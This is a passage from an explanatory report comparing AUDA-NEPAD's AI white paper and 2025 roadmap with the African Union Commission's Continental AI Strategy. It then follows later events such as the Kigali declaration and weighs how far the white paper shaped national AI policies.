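Some of the editing is careless, as the summary describes five pillars and the main text has six. AUDA-NEPAD reports that it collected data on AI adoption through national audits and surveys, but the roadmap contains no figures for individual countries. The "Draft 1.0" label and the disclaimer from 2024 are gone, but the text still credits APET as its author and records no endorsement by the member states.

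The biggest change from the strategy is in AUDA-NEPAD's role. The strategy gives named tasks to the Commission but none to AUDA-NEPAD. The 2025 roadmap designates AUDA-NEPAD as the "lead agency" for AI implementation, responsible for raising money, tracking progress and supporting regulators, while the Commission and the regional economic communities would harmonise policy.

Both documents propose a public dashboard, an index of countries' readiness for AI and a body of expert advisers. AUDA-NEPAD's work would help the strategy if the agency and the Commission mean the same dashboard and index, but if they build separate ones, officials in small ministries would have to report twice. This is harder to settle because the roadmap names an "AU AI Secretariat" as the recipient of countries' reports in one chapter and an "AU STYIP Secretariat" in another, without explaining either.

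### What followed in 2025 and 2026

By April 2025 the AU was presenting its support for member states as part of a five-year implementation plan, the first task that the strategy had set for the Commission. The plan's aims include harmonised national strategies, legal safeguards against bias and misuse, and policies to keep skilled people in Africa, according to an AU statement published by Future Media News (2025). Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, who chairs the Commission, said that the AU was helping member states through AUDA-NEPAD and its specialised institutions. The Commission thus publicly acknowledged a role for the agency, though a smaller one than leading the whole effort. The statement is evidence about the strategy's implementation, but it does not show whether governments have used the white paper.

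African leaders met in Kigali the same month and issued a declaration on AI that promised a fund for African AI. Almost every AU member state signed it, as did the AU itself. The text published as AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) begins by listing the frameworks it follows. These include the Continental AI Strategy, Smart Africa's blueprint, the AU Data Policy Framework and the Malabo Convention, but not the white paper. The promised fund resembles AUDA-NEPAD's earlier proposals, but governments and development banks often propose funds, so the resemblance alone does not show where the idea came from.

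At the time of the white paper, CIPESA had reported hopes for more coherent national policies. Those hopes had also shifted to the Commission's Continental AI Strategy. After the Accra decision, Akana and King'ori expected the strategy to guide countries as they wrote their rules. In its 2025 roadmap, AUDA-NEPAD likewise tells governments to align their national strategies with the continental one.

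This makes the white paper's influence on any one country hard to trace. Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal published AI strategies between 2018 and 2023, before the white paper's launch, so those strategies cannot be its results. A government that has since set up an AI council or a sandbox could have taken the idea from the white paper, the Commission's strategy or many other sources. Better evidence would be an explicit citation, a record of AUDA-NEPAD's advice to the ministry that wrote the policy, or a national law that adopted one of the white paper's more unusual ideas, such as requiring foreign cloud companies to share revenue with the state.
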